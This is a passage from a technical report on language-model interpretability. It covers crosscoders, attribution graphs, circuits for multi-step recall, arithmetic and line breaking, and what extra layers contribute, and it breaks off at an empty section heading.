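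Here $x_{t,l}$ is the stream at token $t$ after layer $l$, and $h_j$ is the feature's activation. In the example, each word on its own has a variance of 0 because all of the feature's activity on that word is in one layer. Across both words, the average layer is 6 and the variance is 9. In the real models, the variance for a single token was typically about 1% to 10% of the same feature's variance across tokens.

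They also compared how much each feature's layer varied across tokens with the spread of all features together over the layers. The ratio would be 0 if every feature had its own fixed layer, and 100% if every feature were spread over the layers in the same way. It was between 54% and 88%, and tended to be higher in larger models. Many features therefore can't be assigned a fixed depth, because the layer where they appear depends on the text, as it did for Toronto in BERT.

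It is less certain that features really disappear after one layer. The shared dictionary gives each feature a fixed direction, so a feature whose direction changes between layers could appear as several short-lived ones. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by translating each layer's activations into directions more like those of the last layer. For single tokens, features then stayed active across somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. The autoencoder also keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer and token, so it could omit a weak feature that is still present in the residual stream.

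### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets one feature have a different direction in each layer. It takes in a token's activations from several layers at once, describes them with a single list of features, and uses that list to reconstruct every layer:

$$f=S\Big(\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l}E_l\,x_l+b\Big)\Big),\qquad \hat x_l=D_l\,f+c_l$$

The matrices $E_l$ determine how much each layer contributes to the features, and the matrices $D_l$ contain each feature's direction in each layer. $S$ keeps only the strongest features, and $b$ and $c_l$ are constants. If a feature's direction changes between layers 8 and 12, a crosscoder can still treat it as one feature.

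Researchers often judge which layers a feature belongs to by the length of its direction in each. By this measure, the features of a standard crosscoder seem to extend over nearly all the layers. Demou and colleagues tested this by setting one layer's activations to zero in the crosscoder's input and measuring how much each feature changed. If $S_l$ is the average relative change when layer $l$ is missing, their measure of coherence is

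$$c=\frac{\sum_l S_l}{\max_l S_l}$$

They used eight positions in the middle of each model, so $c$ ranges from 1, when the feature depends on a single layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all eight. If removing one layer reduces a feature by 80%, removing another reduces it by 40%, and removing any of the others has no effect, the coherence $c$ is (0.8 + 0.4) / 0.8 = 1.5.

In a crosscoder trained on Pythia-410M, features spanned more than 7 of the 8 layers on average when measured by the lengths of their directions, but only about 2 when measured by the removal test. A typical feature therefore depended on one or two layers, even though it helped to reconstruct all eight. The language model may still hold the feature in more layers than that, because if information about a digit stays in the stream throughout, the crosscoder can detect it in one layer and reconstruct it in the rest. Similar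 direction lengths across layers are therefore poor evidence that several layers build a feature together.

Demou and colleagues then made the crosscoder's weights for different layers share a common structure, and during training they hid each layer's activations at random 5% of the time. A feature that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours features that draw on several. These changes roughly doubled the average coherence.

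In a version trained on Gemma2-2B, the most coherent features responded to groups of words with related meanings, such as US states and cities (coherence score 6.9) or verbs of advocacy (7.1). The least coherent features scored 1.0 and responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words. A language model judge classed 3,319 features in this version as semantic, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder.

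This suggests that simple and complex features may differ in how many layers contribute to them, as well as in where they first appear. Tenney and colleagues had found something similar in BERT, where grammar was concentrated in a few layers and meaning was more spread out. But the evidence from crosscoders is tentative. Hiding layers pushes the method towards features that span them, each result comes from a single training run, and the judge does not always reliably separate meaning from surface patterns. The eight positions are also all in the middle of the models, so the study provides little evidence about how models join tokens in the first layers or produce them in the last.

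### Order in training

Crosscoders can also compare the same layer at different times during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, using 32 saved versions of two Pythia models, from before the first training step to step 143,000. This comparison addresses whether a model learns simple features before complex ones, which is a separate question from whether it computes the simple ones in earlier layers.

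Some features, mostly ones that respond to specific tokens, were present in the untrained model by chance. Most others began to form around training step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most features that detect a repeated sequence or depend on the wider context arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31, which means complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Many complex features evidently form before simpler ones.

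All of these features came from one middle layer of each model, so they provide no evidence about order in depth. The order in which features form during training can match their order in depth when one feature needs another. An induction head, which continues repeated text, uses information from a head that attends to the previous token. The previous-token head must therefore be in an earlier layer, and there is reason to expect it to form first. But in a small vision transformer that Järve and colleagues followed through training, the deeper layers settled first.

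## Whether language models compose later features from earlier ones

To show that a language model composes later features from earlier ones, researchers have to do more than find which features appear at each depth. They have to trace how one feature produces another, then check the trace by changing something inside the model. They have done this for a small number of behaviours, such as repeating a name and deciding where a line of text should end.

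### Induction heads

The simplest case needs only two attention heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. An induction head makes "Sally" the likely next word, and more generally continues "A B ... A" with "B". It works in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a head at each token attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity. The position of "Sally" now holds two pieces of information: the token is "Sally", and "Aunt" came before it.
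2. In a later layer, the second "Aunt" produces a query that matches any token with "Aunt" before it. The key at "Sally" matches because of what the early head copied there.
3. The later head copies the identity of "Sally" to the current position, which raises the probability of "Sally" as the next token.

The later head needs the early head's output to find "Sally" this way, so this is a clear case of composition across layers. The recipe is about as readable as the one for curves.

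However, induction heads are weak evidence that language models assemble complex features from simple ones, though they do show that the models chain operations together. A circle detector combines its inputs to detect a shape that none of them detects, whereas an induction head outputs a word that is already in the text. The only new information it uses is the record that "Sally" followed "Aunt".

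### How an attribution graph is drawn

Most of a language model's features also involve the MLP blocks, whose neurons are often polysemantic. To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, trained cross-layer transcoders, which Chatzoudis and colleagues later applied to CLIP. These estimate each MLP block's output from features in the same layer and earlier ones:

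$$a^l=\text{JumpReLU}(E^l x^l),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{k\le l}D^{k\to l}a^k$$

Here $x^l$ is the stream at layer $l$, $a^l$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^l$ is the estimated output of the MLP block. $E^l$ and $D^{k\to l}$ are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as in a sparse autoencoder. The largest version for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with about 88 active at each token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million, with about 235 active.

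With these features in place of its MLP blocks, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as before in half of the test cases, which included only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly but without much confidence. Half is impressive for such a drastic replacement, but far too low to treat the two models as the same.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that make up the difference between the estimated and real outputs. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation at the values from the original run. The input to a feature $t$ is then a simple sum over earlier features, tokens and error terms:

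$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

An earlier feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to a later feature. In an attribution graph, each contribution is an arrow, and the paths of arrows end at the tokens the model might output. Pruning the weak parts removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand.

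One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital" activate features that promote D as the first letter of the completion, and features for "Analytics" activate features that promote A as the second. These combine into features that promote "DA" and then "DAG". Suppressing the features for either word weakened the "DA" features. The acronym features resemble a circle detector, which needs each curve in its proper place, but they promote an output rather than detect a pattern in the input.

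### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have reached the answer in two steps, first identifying Texas as the state containing Dallas and then Austin as the capital of Texas.

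In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then both feed into features that promote "Austin". This resembles the toy corner detector, which needs both of its edges, but the real model also uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals but not those for Texas. When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

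In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate result. They took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and inhibited the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". The second step therefore uses whichever state's features are active, which a memorised sentence about Dallas could not explain. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also worked in some cases, but required stronger activation.

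These tests are rougher than they may sound. Inhibiting a feature here means setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, rather than only switching it off. The method also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on other features match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence, because the method doesn't force these to match the graph.

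The Dallas example is good evidence for composition, but the composition is of a different kind from that in the curve circuit. The model retrieves one fact, that Dallas is in Texas, and uses it to retrieve another. Texas is not made up of features of Dallas in the way that a curve is made up of short lines.

### Adding 36 and 59

It is easier to see how later features are built from earlier ones in arithmetic, because researchers can list every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". One group of features uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Another estimates the sum at around 92. Later features combine the two results into 95.

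The model needs an intermediate step because of how features add their inputs. Suppose a feature receives $u(x)$ from the first number and $v(y)$ from the second, so that its total is $h(x,y)=u(x)+v(y)+c$. Then

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each number and fires when the total is positive. If it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't equal 5, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions and so have the same combined total. A single step of this kind therefore can't produce a general "the sum is 5" feature. The model first needs features for particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and can then combine these into a feature for the sum.

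When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the explanation doesn't predict every detail.

The recipe also holds for other sums. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the features' responses to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the weights between the features. Most of the connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. In this narrow domain, the evidence is nearly as strong as it was for InceptionV1, where one set of weights explained a detector's response to every image.

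Even here, the researchers initially mislabeled a feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5, based on examples from ordinary text. They found the mistake only because they could plot the feature's response to the whole range of inputs, which is impossible for a feature such as the one for Texas.

### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows what information attention moved, but not why attention moved it there. For "Aunt Sally", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" and omits the induction mechanism. When the model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to features at option B, without showing how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

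The error terms are another gap, because the graph doesn't show where they come from. For one prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. The replacement model may also work differently from the original even when their outputs match. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

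The number of steps in a graph depends partly on the method used to build it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it could hide a real process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers.

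Each graph also covers only one prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. The model may therefore build the same output from different features on different prompts. Researchers can also examine weights that apply to every prompt, but many are hard to interpret because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

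Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The examples show that a language model can compose features, but not how much of its computation works that way.

### Counting characters

A later Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), dealt with attention directly. It investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of a fixed maximum width. The model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives only tokens, without their lengths, so it must count the characters itself.

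In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight remain, so the model starts a new line. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

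The character count starts with the token embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer then estimate how many characters the line has so far. Each attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over more recent ones. For example, a head might attend only to the break for the first 4 tokens and not at all after 12. Since a token averages about four characters, the head's output corresponds to a count of about 16 at first and about 48 later, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Other heads switch at different points. Together, five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

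Ten features respond to the resulting count, each over a different range. For example, one fires when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and another when it has about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a rippling curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions, and the ten features mark points along it.

To find out how much room is left, the model compares this count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this by rotating one curve relative to the other. A simplified version in two dimensions shows how. Let the count $i$ be the point $c_i=(\cos\alpha i,\sin\alpha i)$ on a circle, let the width $k$ be the point $c_k$, and let $R$ be a rotation by the angle $\alpha\delta$. The attention score is then

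$$(Rc_i)\cdot c_k=\cos\big(\alpha(i+\delta-k)\big)$$

The score is highest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. With $\alpha=2°$, $\delta=5$ and a width of 50, the score is 1 at a count of 45 and 0.64 at a count of 20. The same rotation works for any width. If the model instead stored each count as a single number, multiplying count by width would give a score that kept rising with the count, with no peak near the end of the line.

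One such head isn't precise enough on its own. For example, one head's output was about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads in the same layer use different values of $\delta$, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

Late in the model, a feature that predicts a line break receives its two strongest inputs from features that detect the approaching end of the line and features that promote the word "aluminum". The model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time.

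The researchers tested these steps by changing the model. Removing the six dimensions of the count made predictions much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the stored count with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also predicted a way to disrupt it. Some counting heads attend to the characters "@@" in listings of changes to computer code, where they mark a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary prompt drew the heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the model's prediction. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that substantially disrupted the model's prediction were related to code or used as separators. This is strong evidence because the researchers' own prediction came from understanding the mechanism, as did the hand-written circuit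 for curves.

Line breaking is the best-traced case of composition in a large language model so far. The model uses token lengths to compute a character count, uses the count to compute the remaining space, and uses that to decide whether to break the line. The analysis also explains why the attention heads attend where they do, which the Dallas graph could not. It leaves some parts unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words made up of several tokens. Line breaking is also a single task that the model performs very often and very well, and such tasks may have unusually clean mechanisms.

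### What equivariance looks like in language

The character-count features are the closest known counterpart in language to curve detectors. Each covers part of a continuous range, neighbouring features overlap, and a rippling curve underlies the family, as Fel and colleagues found for curve detectors. Features with similar ranges also appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, so the division into ten seems less arbitrary than one might expect, although some features split further by line width.

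The rotated curve detectors in InceptionV1 raised the question of what equivariance would look like in language, where nothing can be rotated. In line breaking, it is a shift. Adding characters to a line moves the count along its curve, and the heads that detect the end of a line use a matrix that makes the same movement. In the simplified version, this is

$$Rc_i=c_{i+\delta}$$

This has the same form as the definition of equivariance for images, with added characters in place of a rotation. It also simplifies the explanation, because someone who understands how the model compares a count of 45 with a width of 50 also understands how it compares 95 with 100, just as someone who understands one curve detector understands the others.

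The symmetry is only approximate because a line has a beginning, unlike the closed circle of orientations, and because the features cover wider ranges at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely the curve matches a sum of regular waves, which would suit a perfectly shiftable representation. The waves captured at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible description with the same number of dimensions.

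Equivariance of this kind probably appears where text contains an ordered quantity. Gurnee and colleagues cite work that found similar curves for dates in the year and for the years of the twentieth century. They did not find such a geometry for the steps that choose a word like "aluminum", and described those steps with ordinary features. Most of what a language model represents has no obvious order, so equivariance will probably simplify much less of a language model than it did of early vision.

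### Languages with a known grammar

Grammar is a more natural place to look for parts and wholes, because words form phrases and phrases form sentences, much as lines form curves and curves form circles. The correct hierarchy for real text depends partly on which theory of grammar is used, so several groups have trained transformers on artificial languages whose grammar they wrote themselves.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used context-free grammars, in which rules replace each symbol with a sequence of simpler ones until only tokens remain. Suppose X can become "1 2" or "3 3", and Y can become "2 1" or "1 3". In the string "1 2 1", the 2 could be the end of an X or the start of a Y, and which one it is depends on the surrounding text. The grammars in the study had seven levels and produced strings of up to 729 tokens, with many ambiguities like this. The researchers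 trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models to predict the next token without showing them the symbols above the tokens.

They then trained linear probes to identify the symbol each token belonged to at each level. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the last layer for the hardest grammar.

| Level of the symbol | Standard model | Model with fixed attention | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
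| Second | 97.6% | 98.2% | 49.9% |
| Third | 94.3% | 95.8% | 44.6% |
| Fourth | 88.4% | 93.2% | 59.1% |
| Just below the whole string | 85.9% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

The models had therefore learned the hidden hierarchy, although they were trained only to predict tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li also report that this information emerges gradually and hierarchically across layers. A probe could find the symbol for a complete phrase at or right next to the phrase's last token.

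The attention patterns suggest how the models combine phrases. After the researchers subtracted the effect of distance, tokens at the end of one phrase attended most to the end of the nearest earlier phrase. Dynamic programming, a standard parsing method, would require this pattern because it works out short stretches first, stores the results, and combines neighbouring ones. For example, if a phrase of type B ends at token 10 and one of type C runs from token 11 to token 15, a rule that turns A into "B C" lets the method record a phrase of type A ending at token 15. To do this, it has to look up at token 15 what it stored at token 10.

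Allen-Zhu and Li call this strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, but their comparison with a fixed-attention model gives a reason to doubt it. That model averages over set numbers of earlier tokens whatever the text contains, so it can't attend selectively to the ends of phrases. Yet the hierarchy could be recovered from its last layer at least as well as from the standard model's. Attention between phrase ends is therefore not necessary for forming these features, even if ordinary models use it. Showing composition would also require identifying which weights combine a B and a C into an A, and probes and attention patterns don't do that.

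Transformers can in principle compose later features from earlier ones. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes how to construct transformers that parse fixed-depth grammars from the bottom up. This construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compared attention-only transformers with convolutional networks on the same artificial grammars. To find out what the transformers' last layer represented, they either replaced a symbol in a string's hidden structure with a different one, or kept the symbol and expanded it with a different rule, which changed the tokens but not the type of phrase.

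After training, the last layer of both kinds of network responded very differently when a symbol was replaced with another, but almost the same when the symbol was kept and expanded in a new way. The networks had learned to represent a phrase's type regardless of its exact wording, much as a complex Gabor responds to an edge regardless of which side is dark. They learned the levels in order, starting with the smallest phrases, but this was the order in which learning happened during training rather than an order across layers.

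The convolutional networks needed much less data. If each symbol has $m$ possible expansions, the theory predicts that the number of examples needed to learn $\ell$ levels grows as

$$P_{\text{transformer}}\propto m^{2\ell+1},\qquad P_{\text{convolutional}}\propto m^{\ell+2}$$

With $m=4$ and three levels, the transformer needs 16 times as many examples. The learning curves fitted both predictions. A convolutional network uses the same filter everywhere, so a rule learned in one place applies in all the others. When Cagnetta and colleagues gave each position its own weights, most of the advantage disappeared at the higher levels. The comparison favoured convolution, since the filters matched the grammar's phrases exactly. Still, it suggests that transformers can learn a hierarchy of parts and wholes, but less readily than image networks.

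Real language may also require less hierarchical composition than artificial grammars do. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier findings that transformers do not consistently learn a hierarchical explanation when a simpler, flat one fits the data equally well. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a grammar derived from real English sentences is so much easier than their artificial ones that a model with about 100,000 parameters can learn it. The experiments with artificial grammars therefore show that transformers can compose features hierarchically when the language requires it, but large models may not do so with ordinary text.

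### Composition in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tried to locate composition in five open models without tracing individual circuits. They recorded the strength of each attention head's output as a model wrote out answers to maths problems, then compared the heads in pairs. Their composition score measures information that only the two heads together provide. If you toss two coins, for example, you have to see both to know whether they match. Their preservation score measures information that each head provides on its own.

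Heads with high composition scores were concentrated in the middle layers, and heads that mainly preserved information were more common near the input and output. In one model, Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when the composition heads were removed first, and less when random heads were removed. Removing the preservation heads had the smallest effect.

In a separate test of what the middle layers add to the residual stream, Zhang and colleagues wrote sequences that followed the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A probe trained to recognise the rules with one set of words worked best on the other set when applied to the middle layers. The words in the sequence also became harder to identify in roughly the same layers. This fits the other evidence that language models form abstractions well before their last layers.

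The evidence that composition peaks in the middle layers is limited. The scores for the heads come from only ten maths questions and reduce each head's output to a single number at every step. In the MLP blocks alone, composition increased more gradually with depth, without a sharp peak in the middle. "Composition" also has a weaker meaning here than in the curve circuit. A high score shows that two heads carry information jointly, but not which features they combine or how.

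## Whether added depth brings new levels of features

Deeper language models tend to perform better. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models and found that the number of layers helped predict benchmark scores even after they controlled for width. If layers build a hierarchy, extra layers might let a model build higher-level features. A 48-layer model should then contain features that a 28-layer model lacks, and models should use more layers on hard problems than on easy ones. Alternatively, a deeper model might do the same work in smaller steps.

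A network's effective depth is how many of its layers do new computation that later layers use. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers estimate it with several proxies, which don't always agree.

### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás and colleagues mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers, and mostly used ten school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They chose maths because earlier studies had found that removing layers harms maths performance most.

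They first compared the length of what each layer adds with the length of the residual stream it adds to. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is automatic, because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the stream would have length 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64, so the next layer's relative contribution would fall from 1/4 to 1/8. That decline is gradual, so it would not produce a sudden drop halfway.

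The additions also changed direction at the same point. Much of the first half tended to erase what was already in the stream, while the second half tended to strengthen it. This is only a rough guide, because a layer that strengthens an old feature and also writes a new one can look as if it only strengthens the old one.

To find out which layers depend on which, the researchers skipped one layer at a time. If $c_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the stream and $\bar c_l$ is what it adds when an earlier layer is missing, the effect of skipping is

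$$\frac{\lVert c_l-\bar c_l\rVert}{\lVert c_l\rVert}$$

For example, if a layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) without the earlier layer, the difference has length 3 and the effect is 3/5 = 0.6. The researchers took the largest effect over all tokens and problems, so that a connection that matters only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers computed considerably more than skipping one in the second half did, but the effect on the model's output was about the same. The late layers therefore matter to the output, but mostly don't depend on one another.

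In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier part of the text and looked for effects on later tokens. If the late layers computed intermediate results worth reusing, attention could carry them forward. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Part of this is unavoidable, because only layers above layer 70 can use its output, even at later tokens. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes a modification that substantially improved accuracy on questions that chain several facts by letting lower layers reuse information from higher layers at other positions. So a model may compute some results correctly, but in layers too late for them to be useful.

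The logit lens, which reads a prediction from the model's intermediate layers, showed that the prediction starts to approach its final form at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the prediction for the current token.

However, "refining" can include choosing the answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues tracked predictions through the layers of four models of up to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the permitted letters became the top predictions within the first half of the layers, but the choice between them continued into the second half. The researchers confirmed the first finding by copying activations from a different task, where the answer was "positive" or "negative", into a model answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when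 they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one.

Csordás and colleagues found that late layers have a weak influence in smaller and larger Llama models and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports this too in models trained on protein sequences, where the effect grew with model size. A division at the midpoint is common but not universal. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens, and the model began to combine information across the text only at around layer 40.

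### The same levels over more layers

A more direct test is to compare a shallow model with a deeper one. Csordás and colleagues did this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's.

Layers in the two models matched best at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of 28 in the smaller model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of 48 in the larger one. The larger model appears to stretch the same computation over more layers. If it added new levels on top of the same foundation, layer 10 of one model should match layer 10 of the other, and the larger model's last layers should be hard to predict from the smaller model.

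This is the best evidence against the idea that added depth brings new levels of features, but it comes from a single pair of models. The error of a linear map also depends mostly on the largest components of the residual stream, so it could still be low if the larger model had a few new features that were weak or rarely active.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and to versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. One of their estimates of effective depth was the point where layers switch from erasing to strengthening. The tasks ranged from choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday text (HellaSwag) to school maths (GSM8K) and a difficult maths competition (AIME24). The table shows how far through each model the switch came.

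| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, base | 28 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 28 | 64% | 61% | 64% |
| 7B, base | 28 | 61% | 43% | 61% |
| 7B, long reasoning | 28 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 14B, base | 48 | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| 14B, long reasoning | 48 | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| 32B, base | 64 | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| 32B, long reasoning | 64 | 67% | 67% | 73% |

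Neither harder tasks nor training for long reasoning consistently moved the switch deeper. Effective depth as a share of total layers is also fairly stable across model sizes, though it is highest in the largest models. The effective depth itself grows from about 17 layers to more than 40, which fits the idea of stretching.

The exact percentages are less reliable. When Hu and colleagues instead looked for the layer where the logit lens came close to the final prediction, most estimates were between 75% and 97%, but the estimate for the smallest long-reasoning model on school maths was 7%. They acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable.

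Another measure with the same name is easy to misread. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculate a single number from how similar the stream is at different layers. It would equal the number of layers, $L$, if the stream were unrelated from one layer to the next, and 1 if it never changed. In models with 7 billion parameters or more, which had 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30. That looks like an enormous waste of layers, but they also proved that if every layer adds something completely unrelated to all the other additions, the number is

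$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

For 32 layers this gives 64/33, or about 1.9. The stream stays similar simply because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it, so this similarity is poor evidence that layers do nothing. Fifteen of the 16 models tested scored below the reference value, largely because different layers make similar additions.

### Three accounts of what layers do

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model could use its layers. In compositional assembly, the hierarchy described throughout this report, each layer builds a new level of features from the previous level. In procedural assembly, the layers take small steps along a smooth path from input to output. In ensemble averaging, many similar layers each compute a noisy version of the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

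| Account | What one would expect in the stream | How the loss due to limited depth should fall with $\ell$ layers |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Simple inputs stop changing early, and a deeper model shares its early layers with a shallower one | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Steps shrink as models get deeper, and neighbouring steps point in similar directions | Typically as $1/\ell^3$ after full training |
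| Ensemble averaging | Steps shrink as models get deeper, and neighbouring steps point in unrelated directions | Typically as $1/\ell$ |

The last two predictions follow from how errors add up across layers. In ensemble averaging, each of $\ell$ layers contributes an error of about $1/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, and the final error is about $\sqrt{\ell}\times 1/\ell=1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss (the model's prediction error) depends on the square of this final error, which gives $1/\ell$. On a smooth path, each step is off by only about $1/\ell^2$, so the same reasoning gives a total error of $1/\ell^{3/2}$ and a loss of $1/\ell^3$. Doubling the number of layers would then cut this part of the loss to an eighth, compared with a half for averaging.

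Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the stream. In Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model, the first and last layers turned it by close to 90 degrees, while most of the layers between made small turns of similar size. About 99.6% of tokens followed this pattern. The other 0.4% hardly changed in the middle layers, but the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents rather than especially simple words. Gahtan and colleagues point out that activations at the first position are often abnormally large, so these tokens are probably a poor guide to how models treat easy inputs.

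In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer changed the direction of the residual stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Neighbouring layers also pushed the stream in largely unrelated directions, which is evidence against it following a smooth path.

For the loss, Liu and colleagues used about 200 data points reconstructed from Chinchilla, a family of models that researchers had trained at many sizes and on different amounts of text. They fitted

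$$\text{loss}=E+A\,w^{-a}+B\,\ell^{-b}+C\,t^{-c}$$

Here $w$ is the model's width, $\ell$ is its number of layers, $t$ is the amount of training text, and $E$ is the loss that no model could avoid. The fit sets the remaining constants. The exponent for depth, $b$, was 1.2 ± 0.3. Excluding the first and last layers from the count gave 1.1 ± 0.2, closer to the 1 that averaging predicts.

The formula matches the data well, with an average error of 0.4%, but the Chinchilla models are not ideal for separating the effects of depth and width because their depth rises roughly as width to the power 0.67. A depth term with an exponent of 1.2 therefore falls about as fast as a width term with an exponent of 0.8. The fitted width exponent is 0.98, so the two terms have very similar curves and are hard to tell apart. Models that varied in depth at a fixed width would provide a better test.

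Liu and colleagues tested whether averaging produces such an exponent by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When all 128 layers had the same weights, the state followed a smooth path, and the exponent approached 3 in networks that had finished training. When each layer had its own random weights, the exponent was about 1, and the small networks showed the same even, unrelated steps as language models. They conclude that most layers of a language model reduce error by averaging, while the first and last layers do something different.

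### How far the evidence for averaging goes

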